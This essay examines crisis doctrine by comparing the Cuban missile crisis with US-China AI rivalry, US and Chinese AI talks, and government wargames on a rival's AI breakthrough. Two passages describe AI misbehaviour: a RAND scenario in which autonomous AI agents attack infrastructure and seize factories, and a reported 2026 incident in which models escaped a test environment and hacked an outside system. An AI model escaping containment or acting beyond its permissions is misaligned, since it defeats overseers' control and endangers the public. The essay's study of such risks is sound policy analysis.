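The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (19 September 1962) judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. It said that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to protect Castro, and that they understood an offensive base might provoke the American attack they were trying to prevent. It also said that missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but that placing them there would mean taking much greater risks than the Soviet Union had taken so far. It considered a submarine base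 more likely.

The analysts doubted that the Soviets would send missiles partly because they expected Soviet leaders to believe Kennedy's warning. Kennedy, in turn, could draw a firm line more comfortably because his advisers did not think the Soviets were about to cross it. The warning and the analysts' estimate were therefore not independent evidence for each other.

John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed with his analysts. He had suggested on 10 August that the shipments might include medium-range missiles, and when the anti-aircraft sites appeared he argued that such expensive defences made sense only if they were meant to hide something. He spent much of September on his honeymoon in France and sent his objections by cable. On 20 September he added that a missile base would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position elsewhere, so they might take an unexpected risk to get one.

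McCone summarized these warnings in *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, dated 31 October, when he had good reason to stress his own foresight. But the State Department's historians quote the original cables, which support his account.

The anti-aircraft sites were useful evidence, though not conclusive. Suppose the analysts first put the chance that missiles were coming at 5 per cent, and thought the sites three times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not. The sites would then have raised the chance to about 14 per cent, which was too low to justify an attack but easily high enough to justify taking more photographs.

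The US government had restricted its spy flights. One U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China shot down another, flown by Taiwan, just over a week later. At a meeting on 10 September, Rusk worried about losing a plane over Cuba. The CIA got permission for four flights that stayed near the coast or entered Cuban airspace only briefly. On 4 October McCone complained that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for over a month, so the CIA could not say whether offensive weapons were there.

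Kennedy approved a flight over western Cuba on 9 October, and a U-2 made it on the 14th without meeting resistance. Analysts identified medium-range missiles in the photographs the next day, and Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October. McCone had been right that these missiles were coming, although the anti-aircraft missiles had not kept them hidden.

The estimate of 19 September reasonably described what a cautious Soviet government would do. The problem was that officials treated it as a reason for calm while restricting the flights that could have tested it. They were weighing the small but obvious danger of losing an aircraft against a danger their analysts considered unlikely.

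### Six days of secrecy

Kennedy called together about a dozen advisers, who became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. For six days they kept the discovery secret from the Soviet government, the public and most of their colleagues.

The secrecy gave Kennedy and his advisers time to change their minds. On the first day, most of them, including Kennedy, leaned towards an air strike. On 18 October he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who insisted that Soviet help was only for Cuba's defence. Kennedy repeated his September warning but did not mention the photographs. *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko* (1962) describes the two men exchanging friendly greetings before Gromyko explained the Soviet position.

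If Kennedy had revealed what he knew, Khrushchev could have made a public threat or proposed negotiations before the Americans chose a response. He might also have offered to withdraw quietly. ExComm had considered a private approach and rejected it, partly because work on the missile sites would continue while the two sides exchanged messages.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, supported an air strike. It might remove the missiles before they were ready, but on 21 October General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that it would destroy at most 90 per cent of the known ones. If there were 24 launchers, two or three would survive, each able to fire a warhead of about a megaton at an American city. The bombing would also kill Soviet soldiers, which might lead Khrushchev to attack West Berlin. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise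 attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor.

Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. The quarantine did not remove the missiles already on the island, and opponents objected that it gave the Soviets time to finish the sites. But it left the next decision to Khrushchev, and Kennedy could still order an air strike if it failed, whereas he could not have gone back to a quarantine after a strike.

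Kennedy (1962) announced the quarantine on television on 22 October, quoting the Soviet assurance of 11 September and calling it false. The next day the Organization of American States, to which most countries in the Americas belonged, voted to support him. The September warnings helped his case because he could show that he had distinguished defensive from offensive missiles before the Soviets installed offensive ones.

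Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back, but work on the sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. ExComm had agreed four days earlier that the United States would answer such an attack by bombing the anti-aircraft site responsible. Kennedy had kept the authority to override that rule and decided to wait, which gave the negotiations another day. Khrushchev had less control over his forces, since officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission.

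On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba and said that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided the Soviet government kept that part secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

### Whether the line worked

The warnings did not deter the deployment. Khrushchev had decided on it in May, and the missiles were already on their way when Kennedy spoke. *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), by the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, describes how Khrushchev reacted to the statement of 4 September by adding short-range nuclear weapons to the shipments, for use against an American invasion.

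An earlier warning might have worked better, because a leader loses more by cancelling a plan once it is under way. Suppose Khrushchev expected to gain 10 if the missiles stayed and lose 20 if the United States forced them out. Before shipping anything, he should have gone ahead only if he put the chance of being forced out below 33 per cent. If by September he would lose 6 by cancelling, in wasted effort and embarrassment in front of Castro, he should have continued as long as he put that chance below 53 per cent. A warning that convinced him the chance was 45 per cent would have stopped him in the spring but not in September.

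Khrushchev may also have needed no warning. He sent the missiles to Cuba secretly and planned to announce them in November, after the American congressional elections, so he clearly expected Kennedy to object. He seems to have misjudged his chances of getting them ready before anyone noticed. If so, frequent reconnaissance flights over Cuba would have deterred him better than firmer warnings.

The line had a much clearer effect on Kennedy. On the first day of ExComm meetings, he remarked that he should have said the month before that the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would encourage the Soviets to take further risks. McNamara argued at the same meetings that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. The September statements made it much harder for Kennedy not to act, though he might well have acted without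 them, since he would still have faced a hostile Congress and Soviet nuclear missiles close to Florida.

Theodore Sorensen, who helped write Kennedy's warnings, suggested 25 years later that Kennedy had drawn the line at a point he thought the Soviets would not reach. If the president had known that 40 missiles were coming, Sorensen speculated, he might have drawn it at 100. Sorensen had the benefit of hindsight, but his account fits the meeting of 4 September, where McNamara asked what the government would do and the others did not settle on an answer.

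Because President Kennedy's wording was vague about the response, he could choose the quarantine without breaking his word. Deciding in advance on a blockade or an invasion, as Robert Kennedy proposed, might have deterred more strongly if done in time, but the decision would have been harder to change in October, when officials knew more.

In his 1988 book, McGeorge Bundy admitted that by hiding the promise to withdraw US missiles from Turkey, he and his colleagues had misled their successors into believing that standing firm had been enough to end the Cuban missile crisis. A government that bases its doctrine on one success needs an accurate record of how it succeeded.

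### Why restraint is hard to promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise the United States might need to make, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries even if its lead made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". The promise is meant to reduce a rival's fear of losing power in the future, which can lead it to attack first.

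A country can make a promise credible through costly signals, which are actions that would be too damaging for a government that did not mean what it said. One kind is tying hands, in which a government arranges to be worse off if it breaks its word. For example, a president who makes a public promise risks damaging his country's reputation if he breaks it. Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible even if a future government wanted to do it.

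Tying hands, or making a public promise that carries a penalty if broken, works badly when power is about to shift. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by trampling its rivals and lose 20 by breaking the promise. It would make the promise, wait until its AI was ready, and then break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so the rival would learn nothing from it. The penalty would have to exceed 100 for the promise to distinguish the two governments. A financial penalty that seems large today might also seem small to a country that AI had made much richer.

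The government's intentions can change too. Suppose everyone knows that the present administration is peaceful, but each new one has a 20 per cent chance of being aggressive. The chance that at least one of the next three will be aggressive is then about 49 per cent. A rival might also expect that having the power would change a leader's aims.

Reassuring the rival is easier if it is uncertain about more than American intentions. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then trample China. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If China would attack at anything above 8 per cent, the United States would only need to lower the last figure from 40 to 30 per cent, which would bring the total down to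 7.5 per cent, and would not have to prove that its intentions were good.

Patell and Guest think the United States could begin some measures now, including diplomacy, rules for how the government uses AI internally, and instructions in AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Chinese officials would have to be able to check these measures, which might mean showing them things the United States would rather keep secret. A promise by the government alone might not be enough, because, according to research they cite, Chinese military writers have treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

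They also answer the objection that reassuring an adversary is a needless concession. They argue that the United States would do so for its own benefit, because a war with a country of similar strength would be terrible even if the United States won. But officials who believe in a decisive advantage may not want to give up the chance to use it.

The promises of 1962 were easier to believe. The United States had to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within months, and the Soviets could see whether it had. The missiles were gone by April 1963. Washington never fully formalized its promise not to invade Cuba, because Castro refused the inspections it depended on, but no invasion followed. Invading would have remained dangerous, and America's advantage over the Soviet Union was not about to grow suddenly. For AI, a series of short-term promises that a rival can check might work better than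 one permanent promise.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his embassy sent urgent telegrams to Moscow through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. To save time, Khrushchev had his acceptance of the settlement broadcast on Moscow radio.

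On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone people imagine. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other side an exact text to translate and gave leaders time to think before they replied. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

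American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to explain to Moscow that the planes leaving an American aircraft carrier were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the planes might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

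The hotline was well suited to clearing up that kind of misunderstanding. It would not have prevented the 1962 crisis, because the Soviet government was lying about the missiles, but it might have ended the crisis some hours sooner. Those hours mattered because a local commander could shoot down a plane on his own initiative.

A hotline also depends on the rival being willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have at times withheld contact when relations were bad, which is when the two militaries most need it.

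### American and Chinese talks on AI

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

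American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

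In a 10 November speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

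*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular tests of the channel would help build that habit. They would also show whether the people at each end could reach someone with the authority to act.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

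The scope of the new agreement is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations. An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the agreement on the first reading, but probably not on the second. McNamara had the same difficulty in 1962 with the word "offensive", which could cover either a nuclear missile or a fighter plane. Each government would also find it hard to check whether a human had really made a decision inside the other's armed forces.

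The talks have not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese leaders may see that as an attempt to gain the kind of advantage that would threaten them without a promise of restraint. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained after the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

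The two governments have described the incident channel as being for things that go wrong. If a Chinese company's unreleased model doubled the speed of the company's research, nothing would have malfunctioned, so China would have no incident to report. American officials might still find the news far more alarming than an accident. They could use the channel to ask about the speedup only if the two governments had agreed that it covered such questions, and asking would reveal that they knew about the speedup.

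## Rehearsals and current plans for a rival's advance in AI

American officials prepared for China's first nuclear test mainly by writing studies and memoranda. Much of the public preparation for a rival's advance in AI consists of games in which players act as senior officials and respond to an invented crisis. Governments have also set up committees, testing programmes and emergency plans for advanced AI, but most of these deal with accidents and misuse.

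### How an exercise can produce doctrine

Every minister can support a government policy of not letting a rival gain a dangerous lead in AI-enabled cyberattack, because the policy does not define a dangerous lead or set out what anyone must do about one.

An exercise starts by applying the policy to a specific scenario. For example, the intelligence agencies report with moderate confidence that the rival has an AI system able to break into most of the country's electricity companies. The player acting as energy minister wants to warn the companies at once, while the player acting as head of intelligence wants to wait, because a warning could show the rival how the agencies found out. The players must recommend one course of action before the session ends, so they can't ask for another study. When the organisers review their notes afterwards, they might find that nobody knew who could order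 an electricity company to disconnect its equipment, and that only half the players thought moderate confidence was enough to act on.

Officials can then write a rule that once the agencies have moderate confidence in such a report, the energy minister may warn the companies within a day without naming the source, but only the head of government can approve action against the rival. The rule becomes doctrine if the government adopts it.

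Exercises force participants to make a choice, which ordinary meetings tend not to do. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy's advisers discussed a warning about missiles in Cuba without having to make such a choice. In an exercise that week, they could have had to suppose that the missiles were there and give an order.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND has used exercises of this kind for decades. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1990s exercise about attacks on computer and communications networks during a conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran it six times in five months, changing it as it went. It had already used the same method to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

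The current series, Day After AGI, began in about 2024. Rich Girven, of RAND, wrote in late 2025 that his colleagues had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times over the previous year, which took more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can take part. Ten to sixteen players usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who meet without the president to advise him. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players, who discuss their options and recommend what the president should do. Then the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected turn, and they repeat the process.

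Notetakers record what the players had to decide, what capabilities they wished the government had, and which playbooks they wanted. A playbook is a set of steps prepared for a certain kind of event, much like a contingency plan. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and want to find out what officials will need when one comes. The history of NSC-68 supports their view, since its funding came only after North Korea invaded the South.

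### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to a rival's breakthrough is Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times. In the first turn, the players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

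The players could not easily check either claim. The Chinese deadline showed what the party wanted, but was weak evidence that the programme could succeed. The size of the programme's budget did not prove that it could, just as the American Stargate plan to spend up to $500 billion did not mean AGI was a year away. The American company knew more about its own system than the government did, but it was also asking for help.

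What players recommended depended a great deal on what they already believed:

| What the player believed | What the player tended to favour |
|---|---|
| The first country to get AGI would gain a large advantage | A more aggressive response, even if it made relations with China less stable |
| Falling behind China was a greater danger than AI itself | Slowing China's progress or speeding up American progress |
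| AI's risks to humanity were the greater danger | Giving up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China |

Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Some definitions require only that a system match people at every intellectual task, so players using them might expect years of gradual change. Others stress that the system could rapidly become far more capable than people, so players using those might fear that the contest would be over in months. If a doctrine used "AGI" as its trigger, officials would have to settle this disagreement during the crisis. A better trigger would be something analysts can measure, such as how much an AI system speeds up its developer's research.

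Predd and colleagues found that the more aggressive responses would require "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes". Players often wanted to invest public money, relax energy regulations and give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Congress has to approve the money, regulators have to change their rules, and company staff need security clearances before they can see classified data. Suppose agencies take two months to check the intelligence and three to agree on options, and Congress takes another six to provide the money. These steps would take up eleven of the twelve months before anyone had built anything.

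Haste appeals only to a player who believes both that the rival will finish soon and that its lead will last. A player who expects the lead to be short-lived loses much less by waiting. The players most willing to skip the usual procedure are therefore relying on the most disputed assumptions, and that procedure gives others a chance to challenge them, as the Budget Bureau did with NSC-68.

A government could avoid some of this conflict by designing a faster procedure beforehand. It might give the president emergency powers that expire after 60 days, and require a named sceptic to see the intelligence and reply within two days. The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. That would be hard, because even researchers with no deadline still disagree about it. Officials would be better prepared if they had already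 looked for measures that make sense whichever side is right.

### When nobody knows who attacked

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, China has an AI-enabled advantage in cyberattack. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the players do not know at first who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents do not communicate, and they have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

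RAND ran this scenario four times, and the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents had escaped control, the players wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week and then found that China was not responsible would have alienated the country whose help it most needed.

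Suppose that mobilising against China is worth 10 if China is responsible and −10 if it is not. Cooperating with China has the opposite values, and strengthening defences is worth 4 in either case. If p is the probability that China is responsible:

value of mobilising = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of cooperating = 10 − 20p

Mobilising is the best choice only if p is above 70 per cent, and cooperating is best only if p is below 30 per cent. Between those values, the government should strengthen its defences while investigators work.

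The players reached much the same conclusion without doing the calculations. They looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications, strengthening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The term is a little optimistic, because disconnecting a data centre can make a hospital's records unavailable, and the players said they did not know how much economic damage their emergency measures would do.

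The players also found that they could not carry out many of their own recommendations. They did not know whether the government could shut down particular robots or vehicles without shutting them all down, or how it would coordinate with the manufacturers, some of which were foreign. They wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and they wanted both sides to have used it before a crisis. In the two runs that discussed public messages, players could not agree on what to ask of civilians. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

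This scenario is relevant because the first sign of a rival's advance might also be an attack of unknown origin. A state whose doctrine treated every powerful AI-enabled attack as proof of a Chinese breakthrough could start a war over an accident.

### Other governments and other players

In 2026 RAND Europe used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with fifteen to twenty officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights. The government could put pressure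 on FlowGPT's developer, but it could not recall the second model because anyone could download it.

The officials had no agreed threshold at which AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer was awkward because the state had publicly supported it and would have had to admit a failure.

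The scenario was about crime, so it provides little evidence of how Europeans would respond to a Chinese lead. But the same awkwardness could arise in that case, because a government that has spent years promoting a domestic AI company has a reason to doubt reports that a foreign one has overtaken it.

Some exercises combine an accident with rivalry. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that 119 people played over ten runs, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players most wanted better systems for detecting outbreaks, which would help against an accident or an attack. They disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely. Officials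 would have to settle that question before deciding how far to go in response, much as officials in 1963 had to decide what a Chinese bomb would change.

A US Army exercise reported by Breaking Defense came closer to testing a rival's lead. It was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war, and the enemy's AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences. Executives from 14 technology companies took part, along with US Cyber Command. One question was how much human involvement to require. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, suggested that commanders might accept more risk from automated defences in wartime than in peacetime. If so, a doctrine would have to specify who can make that change and when it ends.

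CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House of Representatives committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent's designers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can play the same part many times, which a human expert would find tedious. But it learned from what China did with earlier capabilities, and a breakthrough might make Chinese leaders behave differently.

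Canada has done some early work too. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the paper that came out of it, urges governments to assess the hardest scenarios immediately but calls its findings preliminary.

### What a game can prove

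Games are good for finding gaps in plans. If a player who once held the job says, even in a single run of one game, that she would not know whom to call about shutting down a network, the government should check whether anybody does.

These exercises are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. If real governments would choose an aggressive option only 60 per cent of the time, six groups in a row would still all choose it about 5 per cent of the time, so six unanimous runs of a scenario cannot rule out that four governments in ten would behave differently. RAND's first 52 runs averaged fewer than six per scenario. The published summary of Two Moonshots does not give the number of players who held each belief or chose each option.

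The players may differ from the people who would decide in a real crisis. RAND's participant list for Robot Insurgency totals 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the third run, one of the twelve players had worked in government and nine were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues sought a wide range of people, which is better for collecting ideas than for predicting what a cabinet would do. A two-hour exercise in a conference room also can't reproduce the fatigue, fear and political pressure of the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis.

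Nobody plays China in these exercises, and the second turn is written in advance, so the players cannot learn whether a threat would have deterred China. The designers' choices also influence the results. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency, which helps explain why players asked for ways to fight a rogue AI.

The same problem affects Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), who draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. They report that races to develop AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These patterns recurred over many games, so they don't reflect the play of just one group. But the rules determine how dangerous a race is in the game, and the same people ran the games and interpreted them.

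A better way to test what drives decisions is to change one fact and compare the results. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did this in "Hacking Nuclear Stability" (2023), a study of a war game with 580 players. Teams faced the same crisis between nuclear-armed states, but some had a secret way to attack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some had a vulnerable system of their own. Fear of their own vulnerability did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first, but it made some more willing to automate their weapons or let commanders use them without further orders. Teams that trusted their secret weapon were more likely to attack the enemy's nuclear forces aggressively.

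That result concerns cyberweapons, and the players risked nothing real, but it suggests that a state confident in its lead may be more dangerous than one afraid of falling behind. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about AGI monopolies is consistent with this.

RAND could test the role of beliefs in Two Moonshots in the same way. It could tell half the groups that intelligence agencies expect any AGI lead to last for decades, and the other half that they expect it to last six months. Suppose 70 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second would choose an aggressive response. The researchers would need about 42 groups in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. With at least ten players in each group, they would need at least 840 people.

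### What the United States has in place

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue that American leaders often foresee the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for its most challenging forms. Their examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned an administration's plans. They want officials to prepare for AI-driven crises whether or not those officials expect AGI soon.

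States need different plans for an AI accident and a rival's lead in AI. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists loss of control and technological surprise as separate contingencies. After an accident, officials want to find the faulty system, switch it off and warn everyone who might have the same problem, including the rival. When a rival pulls ahead, there is no faulty system to switch off and the rival will not help. Officials may want to hide what they know, and the situation may last for years.

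The closest arrangement to planning for a rival's lead is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to create it by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its tasks include forecasting how AGI might arrive, assessing rivals' progress towards it and considering how to counter an adversary that has it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The committee could write the military part of a doctrine, but others make most of the decisions about export controls, talks with China and orders to AI companies.

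The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 addressed detection by telling the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign frontier AI projects and share what they learned with the government's technical experts. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) praised the plan as an ambitious foundation but found gaps in coverage and unanswered questions about who had the authority to carry it out. It recommended contingency plans for AI risks, regular exercises with companies, and a working group led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Most of the dangers it discusses come from misuse or malfunction, such as AI-designed biological weapons, so such plans would still leave out much of what responding to a rival's lead would require.

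On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. In earlier drafts the period was 90 days.

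The order could also give officials early warning of Chinese advances. If the leading Chinese models stay four to eight months behind American ones, officials who test an American model a month before its release will learn what Chinese models may be able to do five to nine months later. They could use that time to protect the systems most at risk. But if a Chinese laboratory made the breakthrough first, officials would have no comparable American model to test.

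On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January. These measures could make an accident less likely, but none of the deadlines depends on what China does.

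The order also told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. That makes the term useless as a trigger for a crisis plan, because it covers Chinese chatbots as well as the breakthrough an official would be planning for.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to carry out the accord. Clayton may let the companies create a body to regulate themselves, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence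 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton has also taken over the White House's wider work on AI policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. This could shorten the time between an intelligence estimate and a decision, since the official who receives the first report of a Chinese breakthrough would also know the companies and their capabilities. But he would have a conflict of interest, because he would oversee both the estimate of the threat and much of the response. The Air Force had a similar conflict during the missile gap, but other agencies could record their dissent. A government that combines the two jobs would need to protect the ability of other agencies to do so.

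### European and Chinese emergency plans

For many European governments, an AI breakthrough would happen in another country, perhaps an ally. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released powerful cyber models to a limited group of users. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Anthropic's model, Mythos, and published an evaluation in April. The European Commission received access to OpenAI's model, and the EU said Anthropic had offered it Mythos after talks. These governments needed a company's permission to find out what the technology could do. A European doctrine would need to cover what happens if an American company, or the US government, refuses access.

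The EU has plans for AI accidents and cyberattacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In June 2025 the member states adopted a blueprint for cyber crises, which sets out how national agencies and EU bodies work together when an attack is too large for one country to handle. An AI-enabled Chinese attack on European power companies would activate these arrangements, but a Chinese lead in AI that had not yet harmed anyone probably would not.

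China's published plans are also mostly about accidents. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI security risks along with older hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. It sorts emergencies by severity, and higher levels of government take charge of the worse ones. At the Politburo's study session on AI two months later, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. China's response to an American breakthrough is harder to predict from such documents than its response to an accident.

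The table compares the main public arrangements. Any of these governments may also have secret plans.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Options | Public line | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Dates set by Congress | Senior Pentagon leaders advise; others hold many of the powers | Forecasts and military strategy | None required before the report to Congress | Preparing for AGI, including a rival's |
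| US order of June 2026 | An American developer is about to release an advanced model | The developer chooses whether to give access | Early access to models, stronger cyber defences | Innovation and security go together | Cyberattack and misuse |
| US accord and Super Intelligence Force | Fixed deadlines | Clayton, with companies that joined voluntarily | Safety teams, auditors, standards | Cooperation instead of regulation | Accidents and misuse |
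| EU cyber blueprint | A very large cyber incident | National governments and EU bodies together | Shared information and a joint response | Governments coordinate their messages | Cyberattack from any source |
| China's national emergency plan | An emergency, graded by severity | The level of government that matches the grade | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | The authorities release information | Accidents and other domestic emergencies |

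The Pentagon committee is the only one of these clearly responsible for a rival's progress, and a calendar date triggers its work. If American agencies confirmed a Chinese breakthrough tomorrow, the president would probably convene the National Security Council and improvise, much as Truman and Kennedy did. The participants would have better technical advice than Truman had in 1949, but no public document specifies how sure they must be or what to try first.

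An accident can also force officials to act while they are still working on the larger problem. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment, accessed the internet without permission and hacked into an outside system. CNAS describes it as the first publicly known incident of its kind. Because it happened at an American company, officials could ask the people who ran the test what had gone wrong. If they had seen only the intrusion, they might have wondered whether a foreign state was behind it, the problem RAND's players had faced a year earlier.

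### A secret framework and a short public statement

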